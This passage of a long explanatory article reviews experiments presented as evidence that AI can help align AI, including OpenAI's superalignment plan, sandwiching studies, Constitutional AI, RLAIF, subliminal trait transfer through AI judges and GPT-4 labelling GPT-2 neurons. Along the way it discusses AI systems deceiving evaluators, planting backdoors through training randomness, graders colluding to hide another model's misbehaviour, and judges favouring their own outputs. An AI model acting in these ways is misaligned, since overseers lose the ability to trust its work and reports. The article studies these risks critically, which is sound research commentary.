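# Research demonstrations presented as early evidence that AI can help align AI

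## The plan to use AI for alignment research, and what a demonstration must show

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, have published experiments in which AI systems do part of this work. The systems label training data, explain the inner workings of other models, criticise code, search models for hidden flaws and, by 2026, run alignment experiments. The companies present these results as steps toward automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work, from running experiments to proposing methods. Each of these experiments is a demonstration, meaning published evidence, offered by its authors or their employer, that AI can help align AI.

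The demonstrations belong to a plan, and the plan began with a weakness in the way developers train chatbots.

### Human feedback and where it runs out

The standard method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at several outputs from a model and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained this way, to a pretrained model 100 times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

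All of this depends on the people who do the comparing, and they can miss mistakes. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave an example from programming in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. If the people judging a model's code miss some of the bugs, the model might learn the rule "Don't write bugs", or it might learn "Don't write bugs that humans find." Both rules fit the training data perfectly, because they differ only on the bugs that nobody noticed. The same problem arises with facts, because judges reward falsehoods they believe and don't reliably reward truths they have never heard of.

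On easy tasks this does little harm. But as models improve, the people checking them can judge a smaller share of their work. OpenAI's examples of the difficult tasks ahead were finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper.

### OpenAI's plan, 2022 and 2023

The August 2022 statement, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, had three pillars: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research.

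The middle pillar is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot evaluate well unaided. OpenAI favoured a version called recursive reward modelling. For example, one model writes a program and an assistant model points to suspected bugs. People can confirm a suspected bug far more easily than they can find one, so they can judge the assistant's work more easily than the program. Developers can therefore train the assistant with ordinary human feedback, have a person and the assistant supervise a harder task together, and repeat the process. As early support, OpenAI cited a model that wrote critical comments on summaries and helped people find 50% more flaws on average.

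The last pillar was the most ambitious. OpenAI thought a solution that would work at every level of capability was probably very hard to find, so it proposed building a system that could make alignment progress faster and better than people can. People would move from producing research to reviewing it, and such systems would help align their own successors. OpenAI acknowledged that this plan might fail. AI assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant. The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with training signals. And the weakest model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless it had been aligned first. If so, the company wrote, "we won't get much help from our own systems".

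OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The methods included scalable oversight, automated interpretability and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the other methods would catch them. OpenAI had tried automated interpretability that May, when it used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older GPT-2. A footnote defined success as providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.

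Leike gave Filan a more detailed timetable in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). After two years the team would know which techniques could align the automated researcher, and after three the researcher would be mostly done. To multiply research output a hundredfold or more, the system would have to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. That was some way off, since the team had tried hard to get GPT-4 to do alignment work and Leike found it "just not very useful". Leike told Wiblin that the first automated researcher would only have to align the next model, GPT-N+1, rather than superintelligence itself, and that GPT-N+1 would then align the model after it.

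Outside reaction was mixed. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a 2023 commentary, welcomed the resources but found no reason to think that the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites half a dozen sources who said the team had never received anything close to that share. One of them added that nobody had settled how to calculate the figure. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Most of the demonstrations date from after the team was disbanded.

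### "Evaluation is easier than generation"

If AI systems produce most alignment research and people review it, reviewing needs to be much easier than producing. OpenAI said in August 2022 that it believed that it was. Leike argued for this view that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation".

Some of his examples are mathematical. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that there is a large class of problems whose solutions computers can check quickly but not find quickly. Other examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. His example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. Writing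 a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 62% of them. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Conference acceptance is a *proxy* for the worth of the research, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one we care about. Leike conceded this second point. He claimed the premise only "for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS", and did not claim that his examples proved it for alignment research.

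He also gave cases where the premise fails. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that encrypted data contains one. Two of his other caveats matter more for the plan. A hostile AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the technique would approve the code. And if reviewers think a program may be too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

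A commenter on an earlier essay by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, had already raised a general form of the objection, that selecting alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects the ones that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people or machines optimise for it. Another participant replied that nobody knows how large the problem is for alignment research. Leike answered in December that every proxy fails if optimised hard enough, but that some remain useful for a while.

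He also replied, reasonably, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be stuck too, since whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it. But this shows only that someone must be able to judge honest proposals. The plan calls for a large number of proposals from systems that developers have trained to win approval, and a reviewer who can judge honest proposals may not be able to judge these. By 2023 Leike himself was describing research to Wiblin as "a difficult task that humans aren't that good at evaluating", and pointing out that fake results have survived in science for decades. Even if evaluating research is easier than producing it, experiments are needed to find out whether it is easy enough.

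### Four claims in one announcement

Suppose a company announces an AI that finds bugs in code, and calls it progress toward automated alignment research. The announcement could be making any of four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. AI helps on a task people can score. Reviewers who use the AI catch more of the bugs that the experimenters already know about.
2. AI helps where people cannot check the answer. It exposes flaws in programs so large or subtle that no reviewer could say whether any remain.
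3. AI can do alignment research. It devises and tests a better way of training bug-finders.
4. That research is good enough to align more capable successors. Developers can rely on the new method to keep the next, stronger model from slipping harmful code past them.

A simple trial can settle claim 1. In the design Leike described to Filan, researchers plant a subtle bug in a copy of a program, show a reviewer either the original or the copy at random, with or without AI help, and count how often the reviewer spots the bug. They should also count false alarms, because a tool that flags every line would catch every bug.

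Claim 2 requires more than a good score on planted bugs. The planted bugs must resemble the ones that matter, and the benefit must persist as the programs get harder and reviewers lose the ability to catch the AI's own mistakes. It also matters whether the AI reports the flaws it detects. OpenAI tests this by measuring the discriminator-critique gap between two versions of one model. Researchers train one version to tell sound programs from flawed ones and ask the other to describe any flaws in words. If the trained version often flags programs in which the other reports no problem, the model has information that its critiques leave out. In OpenAI's early measurements on summaries, the gap was surprisingly small, though Leike found it worrying that it did not shrink with larger models.

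Filan objected that a discriminator trained on things that *seem* wrong to people would share their blind spots, so a small gap would prove little. Leike replied that an AI can plant the flaw and a person can verify the stated reason why the new version is worse, which is easier than finding the flaw. He then admitted that he "probably shouldn't actually use the word ground truth" for the result.

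The step to claim 3 is different in kind, because finding bugs on request is only a routine task within research. Leike divided his team's work into two parts. The first is ordinary machine learning engineering, which consists of writing experiments, running them and reading the results. He expected AI to take this over regardless of what his team did. The second is deciding which experiments would improve oversight at all, on a subject where experts disagree about what counts as progress. To show that AI can do the second part, an experiment must let the AI choose its own approach, compare it with human researchers working on the same problem with a comparable budget, and include a held-out test on data or tasks that the system never saw while developing the method. It must also report honestly what people supplied, since whoever picks the problem and the measure of success has already done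 some of the research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Experimenters will naturally start with tasks that have a clear test of success, and a result there may not carry over to fuzzier ones.

Claim 4 requires a method that works on a model stronger than the one that invented it, and perhaps stronger than the people approving the method. The model that invented it must also not have cheated. Leike told Wiblin that an AI asked to do alignment research has a chance to "nudge us into believing certain techniques are really good that actually aren't". The method also has to work at every step, since each model helps to align the next.

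### Ground truth and the stand-in

To score any of these trials, experimenters need ground truth, meaning a correct answer they know independently of the AI being tested. Without it, they can show that people and AI agree more often, or that people feel more confident, but not that people are right more often. Claim 2, however, concerns cases where nobody knows the answer. Experimenters therefore substitute a question whose answer they know, hide the answer from the participants, and use it afterwards to score the results.

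The best-known design of this sort is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants took multiple-choice tests while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. On exam questions from many subjects, they scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the assistant by itself scored 66% at best. On questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Experts were estimated to score 90% on the first test and 94% on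 the second.

The pair did better than either partner alone, which is a clear example of claim 1. The experiment was small. The researchers counted four people's results on each task, after excluding one unusually strong performer from each. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, feedback that real oversight of this kind would lack. When their pooled vote on the exam questions reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues said that such results do not show that the technique is adequate for more capable systems.

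Later work gave a reason to agree with them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who talked with the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain could have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the assistant. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve. In two new studies, which used questions chosen to be outside the participants' knowledge, the simple oversight methods tested gave no overall advantage. In one of these studies, participants searched the web to check the AI's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A demonstration of the bug-finder therefore has to show that an assisted reviewer does better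 than one who simply accepts whatever the AI reports.

Leike had his own doubts about sandwiching. When his team asked non-programmers to find problems in code with AI help, the participants "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". Experts make mistakes too, and on alignment research, the task he cared about most, "we just don't have ground truth". He preferred planted flaws, which need no expert to label the original. But a planted flaw is also a known answer, so the difficulty becomes whether it resembles the flaws nobody has thought of.

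Researchers have since loosened the requirement but not removed it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy on questions beyond any single expert by using labels that only rule answers out. This makes full ground truth unnecessary, but the specialists must still be right about what they exclude. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still relies on an expert who can judge the finished product. In weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI introduced in December 2023, a small model stands in for the fallible human, and the researchers again have the correct labels.

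A stand-in can show a trend. If assisted reviewers stay accurate as questions get harder and models get stronger, there is some reason to expect them to stay accurate slightly beyond the last point that anyone can check. A single score at one level of difficulty gives no such reason. Extrapolating from even a good trend relies on the assumption that the model behaves the same way when nobody has the answer. Leike described the problem to Wiblin by saying that a model that truly wants to help and one that is only pretending "look exactly the same when we're looking".

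## 2022–2023: AI feedback in place of human labels

The most direct way for AI to help with alignment is to replace the people who compare outputs in RLHF. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried this for judgements of whether an answer is harmful. They trained a chatbot to handle harmful requests without human labels for harmfulness, using language models to apply a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

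### One prompt through the pipeline

The process starts with a chatbot that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, using ordinary human feedback. The researchers give it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. One example is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The process then takes six more steps.

1. The researchers add an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model writes a critique, which points out that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
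2. A further instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The researchers run four rounds of critique and revision on every prompt, each time with one of 16 principles picked at random.
3. They drop the critiques, pair the original question with the revised answers, and fine-tune a pretrained language model on the pairs. They also include the helpful chatbot's answers to ordinary requests, so that the new model stays useful.
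4. The fine-tuned model writes two fresh answers to the wifi question. Another language model reads both and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under one of 16 further principles. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability that the model assigns to each option, so a close call counts for less than a clear one.
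5. The researchers train a preference model (another name for the reward model in RLHF) to predict these labels.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model until its answers score well with the preference model.

Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques in the first step were inaccurate or overstated, and that in large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique worked about as well. They kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, but the experiment is weak evidence that models can find flaws in text. OpenAI later took up that question with its critic models.

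### What people still supplied

AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples given to the models, and 42,496 of the prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. A model generated the other 140,335 prompts.

Anthropic's web announcement of *Constitutional AI* (2022) reproduces the paper's abstract, which says "The only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles". The body of the paper shows that this is roughly right for harmlessness but wrong for the chatbot as a whole. Retellings omitted that qualification. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence lab opens its *Constitutional AI* page with "Imagine an AI that polices itself", and the blog essay *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids* introduced the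 idea as "what if the AI gives feedback to itself?" Anthropic was more careful in a later policy memo, warning that the method is no substitute for testing a system before release.

Crowdworkers compared the models by talking with two at a time and choosing the better response at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which the researchers converted into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels. They were also "virtually never evasive", whereas the older model often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Elo scores only rank models against each other, and a commenter on the Alignment Forum's post about *Constitutional AI* made the fair objection that the abstract calls the assistant "harmless" when the evidence shows only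 that it is less harmful than the alternatives.

A larger problem, which Bai and colleagues disclose, is that the comparison favoured the AI labels. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project whose workers had tended to reward evasive answers. Anthropic told workers in the new evaluation to prefer an answer that explained itself over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore trained towards one goal and tested on another. Without new human labels collected under the new instructions, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the AI labeller and how much from a better statement of the goal.

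Being able to restate the goal easily is still an advantage. When the researchers trained too long, the model became preachy and ended answers to hostile questions with "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the preference model's score as the proxy. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions and pay for new comparisons. But people still found the problem themselves, by reading the answers.

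### Google's direct comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labels more cleanly than Anthropic had. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers, at Google and Google DeepMind, took pairs of responses that people had already compared and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, compare them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

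Human raters then ranked the results without knowing the aim of each model. They preferred longer answers, and both kinds of training produced them, so the researchers also estimated what the preferences would have been at equal length.

| Comparison | Raters preferred the first | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels vs starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels vs starting model | 73% | 61% |
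| Summaries: AI labels vs human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels vs starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels vs starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels vs human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Summaries: labels from a model of the same size vs starting model | 68% | 59% |

AI and human labels worked about equally well for summaries and helpful dialogue, although length explains much of the apparent gain on summaries. AI labels worked better for harmless dialogue, where raters judged 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either kind of training. This agrees with Anthropic's result but is not fully independent of it, because Lee and colleagues took their human harmlessness labels from the same earlier Anthropic project.

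The last row of the table is the most relevant to the larger plan. In the main experiment the labeller was much bigger than the model it taught, so some of the benefit could have been the big model's knowledge passing to the small one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, and after the length adjustment its labels worked as well as the large model's. For helpful dialogue, they skipped the reward model and had the model's starting version score each response from 1 to 10 during training. Raters preferred the result to the starting version 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues call this "strict" self-improvement. It slightly supports Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation, since the model learned to write better answers from its own judgements.

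The small labeller was not a good judge. It agreed with human raters on 62.7% of summary pairs, against 78% for the large one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position 56% of the time, so they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Training can tolerate errors that cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but not consistent errors like the one by human labellers that led to evasive answers in Anthropic's earlier work.

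### From cheaper labels to supervising stronger models

Bai and colleagues presented their method as a response to the problem of keeping AI systems well behaved once some of their abilities "reach or exceed human-level performance". They had tested language models on 438 pairs of responses and concluded that increasingly capable models "should be able to help humans to supervise other AIs". They added that the supervisor's abilities must keep pace with those of the model it supervises, and that the supervisor must remain "aligned with our intended goals and constraints". They also worried that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made, and that developers might release systems that people had not observed enough.

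Lee and colleagues asked on their conference slides, "Can RLAIF replace RLHF?", and presented AI feedback as "a potential solution to the scalability limitations of RLHF". By this they mostly meant the cost of labels, and they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Cheaper labels are useful, but they don't help with answers that no person can judge.

Both papers are good evidence for claim 1, that AI helps on a task people can score, but they don't test claim 2, where people cannot check the answer. Neither experiment required the AI labeller to know anything its overseers did not. Ordinary readers can tell whether a chatbot has explained how to break into a wifi network, or whether a summary fits a Reddit post, and such readers gave the final verdict in both studies. Anthropic's researchers also ranked the responses in the 438 test pairs, and the principles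 had the models apply norms that people already hold and that are common in the models' training text.

Lee and colleagues scored AI labels by their agreement with human raters. They noted that 78% agreement on summaries compared well with an estimated 73–77% agreement among people, though they had kept only pairs on which the human raters felt confident, which probably raised the model's score. An AI that judged better than the raters would score lower on this measure whenever it was right and they were wrong. A high score therefore shows that the AI can stand in for the raters, but not that it can catch their mistakes.

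On harmlessness, the AI labels disagreed with the human labels on more than a quarter of pairs, yet training on the AI labels produced the model that people rated more harmless. AI labels can therefore be better than the human labels they replace, which suggests that judging AI labelers by their agreement with human labels underrates them. But showing this required new raters who could recognise the better outcome, and there might be no such raters when the task is to spot a subtle flaw in a research paper.

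AI feedback was unreliable even on some tasks that people can check. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that AI labellers were less accurate on certain kinds of prompts, and that reward models trained on their labels were poor at judging whether a response was correct. It proposes a hybrid method with more reliable AI annotation for those prompts.

As for claim 3, the AI carried out small, assigned tasks in an experiment that people ran. They chose the problem, designed the pipeline and decided what to change when it went wrong.

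### How widely developers use it

Anthropic applied the approach to its own chatbot. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company contrasts explicit written values with those a model picks up implicitly from large-scale human feedback, and adds, "This isn't a perfect approach". By 2026, AI judges were routine. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, list them as one of two methods now used for much of post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes "extensive use of Claude models as graders, monitors, or scorers" in training and evaluation, and confirms that some of the model's rewards on ordinary tasks came from AI judges.

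AI feedback has supplemented human feedback without replacing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people produced these chats on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Some of this work was deliberate attack testing rather than labelling, but the company that did most to popularise AI feedback still employs people on a very large scale.

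### Judges that favour their own answers

Because AI judges are widely used, their consistent errors matter more. The best documented is self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when judging. The paper also notes that researchers had paid little attention to reducing it. The bias varies widely in size, and some models are biased against their own responses. In *UDA* (2025), which compared large models on one benchmark, models' ratings of their own answers deviated from other judges' ratings by between −38% and +90%. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much smaller differences between model families. Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on models from its family than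 the other judges were.

Self-preference matters more in some uses than in others. In Anthropic's pipeline and Google's main experiments, the labeller compared two responses from the same pool, so a uniform bonus for responses from its own model family would largely cancel out. A preference for its own style would still favour whichever response was closer to that style, and training would push the student toward it. The bias does the most damage when a judge compares models from different developers, or when a company's model helps decide whether its successor is safe, as in the audits of 2025 and 2026.

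When Anthropic tested its own models for self-preference, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest amount on ambiguous questions of quality, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively none. But Anthropic told the models that they were grading their own work, and it acknowledges that models aren't told this in real use. A model that was impartial in the test might therefore still favour familiar text in practice.

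### Traits that pass through data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a stranger problem, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, even though its training data contained only numbers.

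*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Constitutional AI meets this condition because its third step trains a pretrained model on text that a descendant of such a model wrote. Filtering that text for harmful content would not remove a trait that leaves no visible sign, and in 2022 nobody knew to look for such a trait.

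It is unclear how worrying this effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test repeated the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from training, and in 13% when the researchers left the prompt out, compared with 9% for the original model. However, they worked mainly with small open models. Cloud and colleagues had seen the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

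Two studies from 2026 bring the problem closer to AI feedback, because in both the biased model writes nothing. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge instructed to love a particular animal only chose a preferred and a rejected sequence. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for the animal, and training on the reversed choices lowered it. The effect was weak for pandas and clearer for cats and lions. However, the design made the signal easier to pass on. The researchers picked the sequences whose likelihood rose most when the judge's instructions changed from neutral to biased, which removes nearly everything else a judge would normally respond to.

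Kim and Choi removed that advantage and used the judge's whole score in a standard form of reinforcement learning. They tried 48 combinations of model, animal pair, type of text and way of biasing the judge, and found the trait in the student in 17. They could also partly explain how the student acquired it. Telling a model that it loves a certain animal shifts its preference for larger or smaller numbers, and telling it that it hates the animal often produces much the same shift. When the text consists of invented words, the judge favours strings that share letters with the animal's name. The student learns these preferences, and because it is built like the judge, they are tied to the animal in the student too.

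The effects on animals were tiny. A typical successful case changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several cases the student's answers hardly changed. The students were also very small models, and the judge's score was the likelihood it assigned to the text, whereas Anthropic's labeller answers an explicit question about which response is better. But when Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges biased toward rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the students' answers. This bears on Bai and colleagues' second condition, that the supervisor stay aligned. If the supervisor is misaligned, reading its labels may not reveal the fault, and the fault may spread to the models it trains.

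In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers the related danger that Claude models acting as graders might cooperate with the model in training to hide its misbehaviour, but thinks this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, partly chosen at random, and found few important cases that the graders had missed. They also set up situations in which a misaligned grader might overlook another copy's bad behaviour and saw nothing concerning, though another Claude model did most of the grading there. These checks are sensible for collusion, but they would not detect a trait that passes through ordinary-looking scores without any intention to hide it, because each transcript could look fine.

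One possible defence is to use an unrelated model as the judge, or at least as a second judge, since Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Another possible defence comes from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which traces the effect of training on a teacher's text to a single direction in the student's internal activity. Deleting that direction removed nearly all of the effect.

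## May 2023: GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

Bai and colleagues used language models to judge what other models wrote, and in May 2023 OpenAI used one to study the inside of another. A model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or is deceiving its users, so interpretability researchers look for evidence in its internal workings. Much of this work meant inspecting the parts of a model by hand, which is hard to do for models with tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this inspection.

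### From activation to score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It contains many simple units called neurons. For each token, a neuron computes a number, called its activation, and passes it on to later parts of the model. A neuron "fires" on tokens where its activation is high. If a neuron fires on "Monday" and "Friday" and stays near zero elsewhere, a person might label it "days of the week".

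OpenAI's researchers automated the labelling in three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in detail.

1. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 pieces of text and found the 20 on which a given neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 used these top excerpts, with the activations marked, to write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
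2. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron. It received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This was the explanation's score. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the prediction is useless.

Take an invented neuron with the explanation "days of the week", and the sentence "See you on Wednesday morning".

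| | See | you | on | Wednesday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. Multiplying each token's two differences from the average and adding the products gives 60. The squared differences sum to 48 for the first row and 80 for the second, so the correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

Adding a second text, "The Thursday train to Philadelphia", can lower the score without any change to the explanation. If the neuron does not fire on "Thursday" and fires at 6 on "Philadelphia", while GPT-4 follows the explanation and predicts 10 for "Thursday" and 0 for everything else, the score over all ten tokens falls to 0.43. In the real experiment, each neuron was usually tested on ten excerpts, five on which it fired strongly and five picked at random.

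A strength of this design is that the researchers can record every activation, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. But correlation measures only whether the explanation predicts when a neuron fires, and that firing may have little effect on what the model does. Bills and colleagues therefore also measured how much the model's output changed when they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the explanations that scored well, because GPT-4's explanations might have contained information that the simulator could use but people could not understand.

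### Most of the labels were poor

GPT-4 produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 and that the "vast majority" scored poorly. In layer 10, which the researchers used for comparisons, the average score was 0.147, and scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as "not very interesting" and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain. People given the same task wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

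The researchers also varied the size of each model. Explanations improved slowly as the explaining model got bigger. Simulation also improved but did not reach human level. But scores "plummet", in Atkinson and Feucht's word, when the model under study is bigger.

The scores are low partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them. Bills and colleagues tried explaining weighted combinations of neurons instead, adjusting the weights step by step to raise the score. In layer 10 these combinations averaged 0.718. This suggests that the single neuron was the wrong unit to explain, although a search for easily explained combinations will find some whether or not the model uses them.

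The experiment succeeded at labelling at scale in the limited sense that every neuron got a label and a score, and OpenAI published them all for others to use. This supports claim 1, that AI can help on a task people can score, but only weakly, because people did the task better. The main difficulty was the number of neurons. People could check any one of the 307,200 labels, though not all of them, so the result is little evidence about claim 2, which concerns answers that people can't check at all.

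### "Scales with the pace of AI development"

OpenAI's post presented the work as part of the third pillar of its alignment plan, which was to "automate the alignment research work itself". The company wrote that the approach was promising because it "scales with the pace of AI development", so smarter models would find better explanations.

The scaling evidence only partly supports this. Larger models write better explanations, but the models that need explaining are also growing, and explanations of larger models scored lower. GPT-4 struggled to explain GPT-2, a far smaller model that was four years old. The 2023 results did not rule out the possibility raised by a commenter quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, who asked, "Will it require GPT-6 to explain GPT-4's behavior?"

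"Automate the alignment research work itself" is also a generous description of what GPT-4 did. It labeled neurons one at a time, within a procedure that people had designed and kept revising. OpenAI described a more ambitious future goal, in which models would "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" like a human researcher. That goal corresponds to claim 3, which this experiment did not test.

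Apart from the framing, OpenAI was candid about the work's limitations, and so was the press. Jeff Wu, one of the project's leaders, told TechCrunch that "most of the explanations score quite poorly", in an interview that Slashdot reproduced. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed the researchers' warning that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reported in a subheading that GPT-4 did worse than humans. The coverage probably gave readers a more modest impression of the work than the paper's title did.

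The larger hope was to catch misaligned models. The Decoder quotes the paper on deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under evaluation but would pursue other goals once deployed. The experiment offers no evidence that the method can detect this, because GPT-2 had no planted goal or known dishonest behaviour for GPT-4 to find. OpenAI wrote that there was "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal dishonesty. The explaining model might also be deceptive. One answer is to use smaller models that developers have more reason to trust, and OpenAI hoped this would scale to a full audit, but smaller models wrote worse explanations.

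Safety-minded readers discussed the paper in an online forum thread titled *New OpenAI Paper*. One commenter found it "extremely reassuring" that OpenAI was doing this kind of work at all, but expected little from the method. The commenter wrote that if each part of a network needed its own kind of analysis, the result would be "a cute mountain of data that's of no particular value".

### A harder test of the best explanations

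Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the highest-scoring explanations. It sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8.

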